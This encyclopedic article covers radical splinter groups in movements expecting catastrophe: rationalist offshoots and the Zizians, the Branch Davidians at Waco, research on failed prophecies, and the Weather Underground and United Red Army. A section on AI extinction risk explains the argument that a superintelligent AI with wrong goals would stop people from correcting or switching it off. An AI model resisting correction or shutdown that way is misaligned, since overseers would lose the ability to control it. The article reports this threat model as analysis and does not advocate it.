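# Radical splinter groups in movements that expect a technological catastrophe

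## Splinter groups and apocalyptic beliefs about technology

Many movements in history have expected a catastrophe that would end or transform the world, and some people now expect one from technology, above all from artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these movements, and most of the groups that split from them, are peaceful. A few offshoots have controlled their members through fear and exhaustion, and a few have killed. Belief in a coming catastrophe cannot fully explain this harm, since the peaceful majority shares that belief. In the overview *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, Wessinger (2024), a scholar of religion who has spent much of her career on the violent cases, stresses that many such movements do no harm, and that believers change their expectations and conduct in response to events, including how police, reporters and neighbors treat them.

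### Terms

A splinter group is made up of people who have left or been expelled from a larger movement but keep some of its beliefs. Splits are ordinary and usually harmless. In the early days of the National Organization for Women, an American feminist group, a group of conservative members from Ohio walked out of a conference over its support for abortion rights and later formed the Women's Equity Action League. Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019), in *Infighting and Insurrection*, use the episode to distinguish schism from infighting, in which members can quarrel for a long time without anyone leaving.

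The Ohio faction was milder than the organization it left, so not every splinter group is a radical flank, the part of a movement with more extreme tactics or demands than the rest. A radical flank may also stay in its movement permanently. Researchers still disagree about whether radical flanks mostly help or hurt their causes.

An apocalyptic belief is the belief, true or not, that a catastrophe will soon end or transform the world. This is close to the working definition in the Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements, an online scholarly reference work that covers mainly religious cases but includes secular ones. A millenarian movement expects an imminent, total transformation of the world, usually through catastrophe, and generally hopes for something better afterwards. *Millenarianism* (2021), an entry in the same dictionary, extends the term to political movements,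 including strands of Marxism, and describes responses to the wider world that range from violent confrontation through quiet withdrawal to deliberate conciliation.

Wessinger uses the term "avertive apocalypticism" for the belief that a catastrophe is near but that people can still prevent it. Believers have tried chanting, praying the rosary and, in some cases, violence. Concern about AI mostly takes the avertive form. In this view, each person's actions matter far more than they would if God had fixed the date of the disaster.

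A high-demand group claims most of its members' time, loyalty, money or private life. The term does not imply harm, and it also covers monasteries and armies. Brennan's August 2025 essay *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* applies it to a shared house in California whose residents believed that the future of the universe depended on their getting out of bed. The residents also learned to drive and found their first programming jobs while living there.

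### Coercion, organized violence and lone attackers

Writers on these groups often fail to distinguish three outcomes that may have quite different causes. The first is coercion inside a group, in which leaders or fellow members control people through threats, exhaustion, isolation, dependence or humiliation, with or without physical force. This can go on for years without an attack on any outsider. The second is organized violence, in which a group plans and carries out attacks, as the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo did when it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The third is an attack by a lone actor, who has no direction from a group and may know the movement only from reading its essays or chatting in one of its online channels.

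The recent cases include all of these, and some are hard to classify. Brennan describes two groups in California, Leverage Research and Black Lotus, that traumatized members but were less violent than the Zizians, a loose group linked to six violent deaths. Yet the man who allegedly committed one of the Zizian killings seems to have had little contact with the group's central figure beyond reading her blog. Prevention has to take these differences into account. Friends outside a coercive group can remain available to a member who may want to leave, but a solitary reader has no group to leave and may have nobody close enough to notice a change.

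Wessinger sorts millenarian groups involved in violence by their situation at the time. Revolutionary movements try to overthrow the existing order by force. Fragile groups turn to violence when internal strain and outside pressure together threaten the goal their members value most. Her example is Jonestown, the settlement in Guyana where more than 900 people died in 1978. Assaulted groups are attacked because police or other citizens regard them as dangerous, so a group involved in violence did not always start it. A group can move from one of these conditions to another, which makes it risky to judge its character by how it ended.

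### The AI safety communities

The most recent cases come from the edges of the AI safety communities, overlapping groups of researchers, rationalists, effective altruists and activists who work to prevent an AI catastrophe.

The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, an internet forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, opened in 2009. Yudkowsky had already written the Sequences, a long series of blog essays that draw heavily on probability theory and psychological research into bias to explain how human reasoning goes wrong and how to improve it. He later wrote a Harry Potter novel that teaches the same lessons, and in a 2013 survey a quarter of LessWrong's readers said they had found the site through it. Offline, the community is most active in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many members share houses.

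Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people with ties to the troubled groups. Some were personal friends, which made the interviews franker but Brennan somewhat less detached. Brennan finds an implicit promise in the Sequences that an art of better thinking exists, and that those who learn it can join a small elite who will shape humanity's future. Brennan thinks this promise is false and attracts people who desperately need it. Brennan also describes two virtues that rationalists prize: "taking ideas seriously", which means working out all of a belief's implications and acting on them, and "agency", which means pursuing one's goals even by unusual or rule-breaking means. Brennan credits these habits with the community's early and correct alarm about COVID-19, but considers the combination dangerous when the idea in question is wrong.

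Two nonprofits in Berkeley, California, are among the community's central institutions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped found as the Singularity Institute, researches AI safety. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which began in 2012 as a spin-off of MIRI, teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. By its own count, it held about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020. In 2016 it announced that it would focus on people working to reduce the risk from AI.

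Effective altruism is a separate movement with many of the same people. Its adherents try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Some give to global health charities, others work on animal welfare, and a growing share work on threats to humanity's survival. In a 2014 survey, 31% of effective altruists said they had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, but by 2020 the figure was about 8%. The two movements have grown apart somewhat as effective altruism has spread. Since 2023, activist groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI have held street protests over the same worry about humanity's survival.

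These communities have no clear membership. A person can read LessWrong for years without meeting another reader, and commentators have to decide case by case whether such a person belonged to a community.

### The belief that AI could cause human extinction

Many rationalists expect companies to build AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work quite soon, and expect human extinction to follow unless a very large effort prevents it. They argue that an AI able to do AI research could help build a better one, which could build a better one still, until the result is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. Because developers train such systems on examples and feedback rather than writing out their goals, they may fail to notice that a system has learned to pursue something they did not intend. On this view, a superintelligent system with the wrong goal would have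 reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off, and would be able to do so. The mathematician I. J. Good described the cycle of self-improvement in 1965 and, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out, attached the condition that people must be able to keep the machine under control. Most current disagreement is about that condition and how fast AI would improve.

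Many people outside these communities take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, though estimates of it depend heavily on who is asked and on the exact question. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered a question about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very large numbers. When the organizers of a public event at Harvard University asked their audience a similar question, the median answer was between 40 and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection, since people who attend an event about extinction tend to be worried already. In February 2026 the median among 59 leaders in the AI safety field was 25% for extinction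 or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

Some named researchers have given higher estimates. In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic warned publicly of human extinction, and several prominent colleagues supported the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Paul Christiano said publicly that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These researchers know the systems well, but their views are poor evidence of outside opinion, since they work on AI safety and Christiano is a well-known contributor to LessWrong.

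Better evidence comes from larger and more varied groups. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI capabilities could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The statement does not mention extinction. Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT surveyed 272 experts from industry, universities, government and the community, who judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts. The survey used a lower bar for "catastrophe", which included a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion (University of Queensland, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes*, 2026).

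The heads of AI companies have used similar language. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

Whether to slow AI development is now an ordinary political question, and officials are divided over it. President Donald Trump has opposed a slowdown, arguing that China would gain from it. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in October on a poll in which about eight in ten American adults said it was very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control.

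Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that speculation about extinction draws attention away from the discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to workers' rights that AI already causes. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) doubted that a public debate "dominated by a few powerful voices" reflected the field's views, so they surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers.

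Fear of extinction from AI is an apocalyptic belief by the definition above. So was fear of nuclear war in 1962, when the missiles in Cuba were a real danger. The label groups beliefs that have some of the same effects on the people who hold them, and it doesn't imply that they are false. Whether the fear about AI is correct depends on how AI systems acquire goals and how quickly they improve. Even if a movement is right about a danger, its members can still mistreat one another over it.

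### The dispute over the word "cult"

Journalists have called several of these groups "cults", and some current and former rationalists have called parts of their own community "cult-like". Scholars of religion mostly avoid the word. One reason, given by Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024) in *The C word*, is that people mean different things by it. A speaker may mean a controlling environment, a dishonest leader, or merely a theology that differs from their own, so Thomas and Graham-Hyde recommend asking which is meant. The sociologist James Richardson was harsher in 1993, arguing that scholars who keep the term help those who use it as "a social weapon against new and exotic religious groups" (quoted in *A Genealogy of a Subject Heading*).

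The word "cult" also often implies that leaders "brainwash" recruits into new personalities. The Conversation's *Why the label cult gets in the way of understanding new religions* finds no proof of this, and notes that strict discipline and obedience are just as typical of the Catholic Church and the US Marine Corps. The label can also do harm. Wessinger believes the assumption that the Branch Davidians were a "cult" played a major part in the violence that federal agents used against them near Waco, Texas, in 1993.

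San Diego State University's *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?* records that scholars who use neutral terms instead of "cult" are called "cult apologists" by their opponents. These opponents have a reasonable fear that careful vocabulary will make abuse sound like an unusual lifestyle. Thomas and Graham-Hyde answer that avoiding the word does not mean endorsing a group. They also accept that the word helps some survivors describe what happened to them.

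The term "cult" has a further drawback in explaining why some groups turn violent, because it combines strange beliefs with control over members. People disagree about which of the two matters more, and the term "high-demand group" leaves that question open. Brennan writes that many academics treat the beliefs of abusive groups as a cover story for sleep deprivation, isolation and manipulation. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted instead that the beliefs did the damage and the isolation made it worse.

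### How the known cases came to be known

Almost every group in this literature is there because it ended badly. According to *New Religious Movements*, most scholarship on millenarian movements deals with the catastrophic kind because failed prophecies and violence are dramatic. Journalism is selective in the same way. Brennan counts about half a dozen odd groups among the rationalists, but the essay leaves some unnamed for privacy, and these seem to have done no harm beyond holding bad opinions. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional", so a murder among them gets attention that an ordinary murder does not.

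Cases that come to light in this way can show how a group moved step by step from expecting a disaster to causing harm, but not how often that happens, because groups that held similar beliefs and then drifted apart for ordinary reasons, such as rent or boredom, left very little to study.

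## From the Millerites to the Branch Davidians, 1844 to 1993

More than 80 people died in 1993 in a confrontation between federal agents and the Branch Davidians near Waco, Texas. The Branch Davidians came at the end of a line of splinter groups that began with a failed prediction in 1844. Members of these groups quarreled over dates, doctrine, property and the right to be called a prophet, but for almost all of that time they attacked no one.

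### Splits and failed dates before Koresh

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher from New York State, taught in the 1830s and 1840s that the Bible's prophecies could be decoded to show when Christ would return. His followers, the Millerites, settled on October 22, 1844. Christ did not return that day, which Adventists call the Great Disappointment, and many Millerites gave up. Of those who remained, some decided that the date was wrong, while others concluded that it was right but marked an event in heaven. This second group went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church, with Ellen G. White as its prophet. Because Adventists accepted that a living prophet could add to what the Bible had revealed, any member could later claim a newer revelation than the leader's.

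In 1929 Victor Houteff, a Bulgarian immigrant who taught Sabbath school in Los Angeles, argued that the Seventh-day Adventist Church had grown comfortable and no longer expected Christ soon. He wanted to call 144,000 of its members, a number from the Book of Revelation, into a purer body. The church expelled him in 1930. Five years later he and twelve followers bought 189 acres near Waco and named the place Mount Carmel. Wessinger's earlier book, *How the Millennium Comes Violently*, describes a clock they set into the floor of the main building, with its hands close to eleven. They expected to move soon to Palestine, where they believed God's kingdom would begin. Twenty years later they were still in Texas, mailing tracts to more than 100,000 Adventists.

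Houteff died in 1955, and his widow Florence took over. That year she announced that the final war would break out in the Holy Land on April 22, 1959. Between 500 and 1,000 people sold their possessions and gathered at Mount Carmel, by then a larger property nine miles east of the city. The date passed and nobody died, but her followers had lost their homes and savings, and all but about fifty of those who had gathered left. Florence Houteff admitted three years later that her prophecies had been wrong, sold most of the land and moved away.

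Benjamin Roden had meanwhile announced a rival message, claiming to be the "Branch" foretold in the Book of Zechariah. He added Jewish festivals such as Passover to the Saturday Sabbath that Adventists already kept. His group, the Branch Davidians, won legal control of the remaining 77 acres in the 1960s. When he died in 1978, his widow Lois and their son George both claimed to be his successor. Lois prevailed, helped by a revelation that the Holy Spirit was female.

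Vernon Howell moved to Mount Carmel in 1981. He was a 22-year-old carpenter who had left school in the eleventh grade and knew long passages of the Bible by heart. Lois Roden began promoting him as the next prophet. George Roden, who regularly carried an Uzi, drove Howell and his supporters off the property in 1985, and they built a camp elsewhere in Texas.

In November 1987 Roden dug up the coffin of a resident who had died twenty years earlier and challenged Howell to a contest to raise her from the dead. Howell reported him to the sheriff's office, which wanted photographs of the corpse before it would act. Howell and several armed men went at night to take the photographs, and Roden suffered minor wounds in the gunfight that followed. A jury acquitted Howell's companions of attempted murder but could not agree on a verdict for Howell. While Roden was in jail on another matter, Howell's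 group paid $62,000 in overdue taxes and took possession of Mount Carmel. Roden killed a man in 1989. A court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and sent him to a mental hospital.

Howell changed his name to David Koresh in 1990, after King David and the Persian king Cyrus, whose name in Hebrew is Koresh. He accepted the prophets before him and identified them with the angels who announce the end of the world in Revelation: Miller was the first two, White the third, Houteff the fourth, the two elder Rodens the fifth and sixth, and Koresh the last.

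### Koresh's control over members

About 130 people lived at Mount Carmel in early 1993. A third of them were British and more than half were not white. Most had been Seventh-day Adventists, since Koresh recruited best among people who already believed in modern prophets and an approaching end. In Revelation, only a figure called the Lamb can open the seven seals on a scroll. Koresh said he was the Lamb, and his followers accepted him because he seemed able to explain the seals.

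Koresh used this authority to sexually abuse girls. In 1984 he had legally married a 14-year-old. In 1986 he took another 14-year-old as a "wife", and within about a year he had also taken his legal wife's 12-year-old sister and girls of 16 and 17. Parents consented because they believed that his children would rule in God's kingdom. Some of the girls went through legal marriages to other men in the group, which protected Koresh from statutory rape charges. A former member told Congress in 1995 that Koresh sexually abused her in a motel room when she was ten.

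In 1989 Koresh extended his claims to the adults. Under a teaching he called the "New Light", every woman in the community was his wife, including those already married, and every other man had to be celibate. Marc Breault, one of his best recruiters, left with his wife that September over the new doctrine and the abuse of girls. Breault then spent several years warning other members, journalists and officials in two countries. Texas child protection workers visited Mount Carmel and interviewed children privately, but closed the case in April 1992 for lack of evidence.

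Wessinger rejects the idea that members could not think for themselves. Some worked outside the community, and Steve Schneider, Koresh's chief lieutenant, told an FBI negotiator that he tested Koresh's teachings against the Bible every day. That is fair evidence that Schneider was reasoning, but his wife had by then had a daughter with Koresh, and he was reasoning within a system in which Koresh supplied the interpretations.

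### The raid, the siege and the fire

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), the federal agency that raided Mount Carmel, had no authority over child abuse. It began investigating in 1992 after a delivery driver reported a parcel of hand grenade casings. Koresh and a colleague bought and sold guns for income, and the group also kept weapons for the final battle it expected. The ATF suspected them of illegally converting rifles into machine guns, and obtained a warrant to arrest Koresh for possessing a destructive device. ATF planners chose a surprise raid because former members had told agents that Koresh would not surrender and that a siege might end in mass suicide, as at Jonestown.

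On the morning of February 28, 1993, a journalist looking for Mount Carmel asked directions from a mail carrier who happened to be Koresh's brother-in-law. Koresh learned of the ATF raid within minutes, while an undercover agent was with him. The agent left and telephoned his commanders. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Poor Leadership Doomed Raid on Cult, Probe Finds*, 61 agents recalled one commander saying, "Hurry up. They know we're coming." Seventy-six agents went in. Each side has accused the other of firing first. Four agents and five Davidians died, and that afternoon ATF agents shot dead a sixth Davidian as he tried to return home. A member who testified for the prosecution said that another Davidian, with Koresh's permission, had killed two of the five to end their suffering from wounds.

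The FBI took over the next day and surrounded the building. The siege lasted 51 days. According to the Justice Department's *Report to the Deputy Attorney General on the Events at Waco, Texas* (1993), FBI negotiators talked to 54 people inside for about 215 hours. Koresh promised on March 1 that everyone would leave if radio stations broadcast his sermon. A station and a Christian network played it the next day, but he then announced that God had told him to wait. In all, 14 adults and 21 children came out, the last on March 23.

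While negotiators tried to win the Davidians' trust, the FBI's tactical teams cut off the electricity, crushed vehicles and played recordings of sirens, dentists' drills and dying rabbits through the night. The Justice Department concedes that the two efforts sometimes conflicted. On March 21, the day seven adults left, the FBI turned on the loudspeakers, and Koresh and Schneider angrily said that no one else would leave. James Tabor, a scholar of religion who compiled a log of the siege, found that such pressure tended to come just when adults were starting to leave in numbers. The Justice Department thought Koresh had expelled most of those who left because he considered them weak or troublesome. If so, the tactics may have prevented fewer departures than Tabor's log suggests.

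Attorney General Janet Reno approved a plan to force people out with tear gas, released gradually over 48 hours. Commanders could release it faster if the Davidians fired. FBI tanks began inserting the gas at about 6 a.m. on April 19, and agents reported gunfire within two minutes. By late morning the tanks were breaking down walls and staircases. The adults had gas masks, but there were none for the children. Fires broke out shortly after noon and spread quickly in a strong wind. Nine people escaped. The Justice Department counted 75 dead, 25 of them children under 15, while Wessinger gives 74 dead and 23 children. At least 17 had died of gunshot wounds.

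### The dispute over the authorities' part

Accounts of Waco differ on who started the fire and on whether better decisions would have kept everyone alive. The evidence on the fire is fairly strong. The Justice Department concluded that Davidians lit it in at least three places, relying on independent arson experts, infrared video, an eyewitness and statements by survivors. Other survivors said tanks had knocked over lamps.

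The matter came up again in 1999 because the FBI had failed to disclose its use of some pyrotechnic devices on the last day. Reno appointed a former senator, John Danforth, to investigate. In November 2000 his Office of Special Counsel (2000) reported that government agents had neither started the fire nor shot at the Davidians on April 19. A civil jury had also cleared the government that July. Ramsey Clark, a former attorney general who represented the plaintiffs, rejected the findings and told the Los Angeles Times, in *Report Clears Feds in Deaths of Davidians*, that Danforth had "failed to look at what really happened".

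In *Interim Report to the Deputy Attorney General Concerning the 1993 Confrontation*, Danforth (2000) wrote that he was looking for "bad acts", such as deliberate killing, and not for bad judgment. Reviews that did examine judgment were harsh. The Treasury Department's September 1993 report on the raid, quoted in Time's *Tripped Up by Lies*, concluded that field commanders had made "inaccurate and disingenuous statements" to hide their errors. The department then replaced the ATF's entire top management. A 1996 majority report of the U.S. House of Representatives called the ATF's investigation incompetent, accused the agency of inventing a drug laboratory at Mount Carmel to get military help, and described the decision to end the siege as "premature, wrong, and highly irresponsible". It also found that the tear gas might have directly caused some of the deaths.

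Several scholars argue that the authorities misread the group from the beginning. The sociologist Stuart Wright objected to officials' and reporters' reliance on anti-cult activists, which he compared to consulting the Ku Klux Klan about racial minorities. The comparison is unfair to Breault, who was right about the abuse and, by his own account, had urged the ATF to lure Koresh away from Mount Carmel and arrest him without force. But some of the activists' warnings were poor, including a prediction of a mass suicide in April 1992 that never took place. John Hall, a sociologist who has also written on Jonestown, thinks commanders were so afraid a siege would end in mass suicide that they hurried into the raid even after losing surprise.

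Tabor and another scholar of religion, Phillip Arnold, tried to help end the siege peacefully. They had noticed that Koresh kept adjusting his interpretations to fit events. He had taught that the final battle would come in Israel in 1995, until the Gulf War and growing opposition at home persuaded him that it might start in Texas. The raid seemed to confirm this. On April 1 Tabor and Arnold went on a radio program that the Davidians followed and argued from Revelation that the deaths it foretells need not come yet. On April 14 Koresh wrote to his lawyer that he would come out once he had written a short book on the seven seals, but nobody told Reno about the letter. He finished the first part within days, and a survivor carried it out of the fire on a computer disk.

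Wessinger regards this as proof that the approach was working. She estimates that Koresh would have finished in about twelve days, and argues that there would have been no fire without the tanks. The disk does show that he was writing. No one can know whether he would have kept his word, and after March 2 the FBI had reason to doubt it. Still, waiting two more weeks would have been much less risky than sending tanks into a building with children inside. The FBI's own behavioral specialists, Pete Smerick and Mark Young, had warned that force would confirm Koresh's prophecies and could get people killed. Smerick later said that superiors had pressed them to change their advice.

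In 1994 a jury acquitted eleven surviving Davidians of conspiring to murder federal agents but convicted several of lesser crimes, including aiding voluntary manslaughter. Jurors told reporters they had expected light sentences, but the judge gave five of the defendants forty years each.

### What failed predictions do to a group

In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the best-known account of failed prophecy, the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter argued that people who have invested heavily in a belief, and have fellow believers around them, will keep it when events disprove it and will recruit harder to reassure themselves. They offered the Millerites as one example. To observe the process directly, they and several paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who expected a great flood on December 21, 1954, and a rescue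 by flying saucers beforehand. The saucers did not come, and early on the 21st Martin received a message that the group's goodness had saved the world. Members who had been turning reporters away then began telephoning them. The book became a founding text for the theory of cognitive dissonance, about the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) draws on Festinger's newly opened papers and reaches a very different view. Thomas Kelly found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood date. It had sent its prophecy to magazines, at least one of which printed it, and the researchers' notes describe "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids" when teenagers visited. The researchers had also interfered a great deal. Martin believed that Riecken was a spiritual authority, and he played along. On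 the crucial night he scorned her first explanation for the failure, went outside, and came back declaring that his doubts were gone. She wrote the hopeful message, which the book treats as the group's own response, only after he said this. Another observer faked messages from extraterrestrials.

The group broke up soon afterwards. Martin told a flying saucer magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected to be picked up physically, and none of the two dozen later books of her teachings defends the prediction. The evidence of interference is hard to dispute because it comes from the researchers' notes. Kelly's case that belief died is a little weaker, because it rests partly on what later writings leave out, and Martin and her closest followers still believed in messages from space. *When Prophecy Fails* blames the breakup on outside trouble, including threats to commit Martin to a mental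 hospital.

Later studies give little evidence of a burst of recruiting. As Kelly summarizes them, a 1962 study of Pentecostals found none, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that recruitment fell after failed dates. A Baha'i group studied in the early 1980s lost members and enthusiasm. Scholars disagree more about whether groups usually survive. J. Gordon Melton argued in 1985 that testing tends to strengthen religious groups, and Lorne Dawson concluded in 1999 that many survive. Kelly replies in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that surviving groups are easier to find and study, and that the most common outcome is the end of the group. He also finds that groups do better when they base a prediction on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than on a leader's private revelations.

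The Adventist line fits this last finding. After the disappointments of 1844 and 1959, believers could return to the same text to look for their error, and a minority did. Neither group turned on outsiders. The killing in 1993 came when a prophecy appeared to be coming true, as armed agents of the government that Koresh called Babylon arrived. Koresh had contributed by arming his followers and teaching them to expect such an attack, and much of the remaining responsibility lies with commanders who ignored warnings on February 28 and again in April. Some of his surviving followers calculated that he would return on December 13, 1996, but that date passed quietly. Other Davidian groups descended from Houteff's regard Koresh as a false prophet.

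## The Weather Underground and Japan's United Red Army, 1969 to 1972

Around 1970, some students in the United States and Japan concluded from Marxism and the Vietnam War that a world revolution had already begun and that anyone who waited would miss it. Most activists around them disagreed and kept to ordinary protest. Two small groups that went into hiding, the Weather Underground and the United Red Army, used harsh criticism sessions to turn students into fighters, and members of both soon died. The Weather Underground then gave up its plans to kill people, but in the United Red Army's mountain camps the first death led to eleven more.

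### The split in Students for a Democratic Society

Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) was the largest radical student organization in the United States. By its national convention in Chicago in June 1969, its leaders were fighting the Progressive Labor Party, a disciplined Maoist group whose members had been joining SDS chapters to take them over. Progressive Labor wanted students to ally with workers and distrusted nationalism of every kind, including the Black Panthers'. Its opponents backed the Panthers and the Vietnamese communists, and each side called the other counterrevolutionary. Bernardine Dohrn, a national officer, led the opponents out of the hall, and they returned to announce that they had expelled Progressive Labor.

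The faction that took over the national office called itself Weatherman, after a line in a Bob Dylan song. In its founding statement, the group argued that the Vietnamese and Black Americans were already defeating American imperialism, and that white radicals had to open another front at home. It tried to win recruits by being more militant than its rivals. In September about twenty members ran through Harvard's Center for International Affairs, smashing windows and hitting professors. In October the group called for thousands of young people to come to Chicago and fight the police, but only a few hundred came to the action, known as the Days of Rage. Fred Hampton, the Panthers' leader in Illinois, publicly condemned it as reckless. When police shot Hampton dead in his apartment that December, many in Weatherman took the killing as proof that the war had started.

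### The collectives and the explosion of March 6, 1970

Weather Underground members lived in collectives, shared houses where they pooled their money and slept little. Leaders broke up couples because they believed private love competed with loyalty to the group. In criticism sessions, a practice borrowed from Chinese communism, the others questioned one member for hours, sometimes all night, about cowardice, racism or attachment to comfort. Anyone who objected seemed to confirm the charge, so the quickest way to end a session was to confess. The sessions were coercive, even though everyone had volunteered for them. Still, members could leave, and many did.

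In early 1970 Weatherman's leaders closed the SDS national office, about eight months after winning control of it, and the remaining members scattered into small secret cells. One cell, led by Terry Robbins, built bombs in a Manhattan townhouse to use at a dance for noncommissioned officers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. On March 6 a bomb went off in the basement and killed Robbins, Diana Oughton and Ted Gold. Two other members, Cathy Wilkerson and Kathy Boudin, climbed out of the ruins.

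That spring the surviving leaders met on the California coast. They decided against attacks meant to kill and expelled John Jacobs, who had argued most strongly for such attacks. In December Dohrn issued a public statement that blamed the deaths on a "military error", the belief that only armed action counted as revolutionary. The Weather Underground, as the group now called itself, went on bombing for several years, hitting targets that included the Capitol in 1971 and the Pentagon in 1972. It usually struck empty rooms and telephoned warnings first. Members gave moral reasons for the change, but they also had practical ones, since they depended on sympathizers for money and places to hide, and many of those people would not have helped killers.

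How much the national leaders knew about the Fort Dix plan is still disputed. Veterans have tended to attribute it to one cell, which suits the surviving leaders. New Politics' *Weather Underground Rises*, about a 2006 workshop at Columbia University where Dohrn spoke, accuses veterans of trying to "rehabilitate, cleanse, and perhaps revive" the group. The later bombings killed nobody, partly through luck. In August 1970 an unconnected group bombed an army research center in Madison, Wisconsin, at night after phoning in a warning, and still killed a researcher who was working late.

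### Police pressure and going underground

Japan's student movement had been larger and more disruptive than the American one, with strikes that closed 162 university campuses for days or months. Slater and Steinhoff (2024), in *Rejecting the Radical New Left*, date a change in the state's attitude to January 1969, when riot police fought for two days to clear students from the University of Tokyo. As street clashes grew rougher that year, mainstream organizations stopped marching with the students, and the student groups split over tactics. Police arrested thousands, and the most radical of those still free went into hiding or left the country.

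*Disappearing Social Movements* (Zwerman, Steinhoff and della Porta, 2000) compared sixteen underground groups from the United States, Japan, Germany and Italy and found much the same pattern in all four countries. When repression increased at the height of a wave of protest, activists went underground if they were committed to certain ideas and had personal ties to others who were going. The strains of hiding then affected the kind of violence they used, and that violence changed the course of the wider protest.

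When moderates in Japan left the protests, the people who remained were more militant and easier for police to single out. Hiding protected them from arrest but cut them off from anyone who might have told them they were wrong, and their attacks drove more moderates away. Della Porta writes that the choice to go underground "triggers a spiral of radicalization" and turns political organizations into "military sects". Rivalry adds to the pressure. *Clandestine Political Violence*, by della Porta, has a chapter on "competitive escalation", a term that describes both SDS in 1969 and the Japanese factions well.

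All sixteen groups went underground, so comparing them cannot show how many activists under the same pressure chose not to. The groups' own actions also contributed. Weatherman's leaders chose secrecy before federal prosecutors charged them in April 1970, although many already faced local charges from the Days of Rage. The Japanese factions were wanted for robbery and hijacking.

### Two hunted factions in the mountains

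The Red Army Faction split from a larger student organization in 1969. It hijacked an airliner to North Korea in 1970 and robbed banks and post offices in 1971. By then its founders were in jail or abroad, and Mori Tsuneo led it (Japanese names here put the family name first). The Revolutionary Left, led by Nagata Hiroko, was a Maoist group strongly committed to women's liberation. It had stolen guns from a shop but was short of money, while Mori's group had money but too few guns. The two groups agreed in July 1971 to unite as the United Red Army. Police searches of apartments had made it hard to hide in the city, so they moved to cabins in the mountains northwest of Tokyo, where the 29 members began training together in December.

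Most of what is known about the next two months comes from survivors. The sociologist Patricia Steinhoff used six of their autobiographical books, the records of two group trials, and years of interviews and letters with three central participants in prison. In *Death by Defeatism and Other Fables* (1992), she argues that quite normal people reached these results through ordinary social processes. The survivors had taken part in the beatings, so they have an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also leaves out that one of the factions, the Revolutionary Left, had killed two members in August 1971 after they ran away from its first mountain base (Nippon.com, *Terror in Japan*). Some of those who arrived in December therefore already knew that people who left could be killed.

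### From self-criticism to killing

During the joint training, Nagata criticized Toyama Mieko, the only woman in the Red Army contingent, in front of everyone for being too feminine. The Revolutionary Left was used to such criticism, but the Red Army members had never seen it, and Toyama said nothing. Mori was protective of her but also fascinated by the method. After conferring with his colleagues, he presented a theory that before the group could fight, each member had to become "communized" by finding and removing their own bourgeois attitudes with the help of group criticism. He never defined what a communized person would be like, so only he could tell when someone had become one. Until then, a person under criticism could not leave the camp. The others agreed enthusiastically, because they had come to be changed and expected to pass.

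The first penalties were mild, such as extra rifle drill while thinking about one's faults. In late December Mori chose two members of the Revolutionary Left, Kato Yoshitaka and Kojima Kazuko, and the group sat them at a table with writing materials to work out what was wrong with them. When their answers did not satisfy him, he had them separated, made them kneel in the formal posture and stopped their food. One night Kojima said that Kato had molested her as they slept. Nagata was furious, and Mori ordered the others to beat them both.

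When they were beaten, both confessed to more sexual behavior. Mori concluded that beating worked, since it had produced confessions that hunger had not, and he announced that the group had reached a "new level". He had the two tied to posts. When some members hung back, Nagata urged them to join in. Mori also made it a principle that helping to beat a comrade was part of one's own communization, so reluctance was now taken as a sign that a member was not yet communized. Kato's two teenage brothers were in the camp.

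Two days later Mori made Ozaki Atsuo, who was small and weak, box with the much stronger Sakaguchi Hiroshi, Nagata's husband. The others then tied Ozaki upright and beat him at intervals. When he thanked Mori for it, the leaders took this as an attempt to win favor and held it against him. He died on New Year's Eve. Nagata was a pharmacist and several of the women were nurses, yet nobody had admitted how badly he was hurt.

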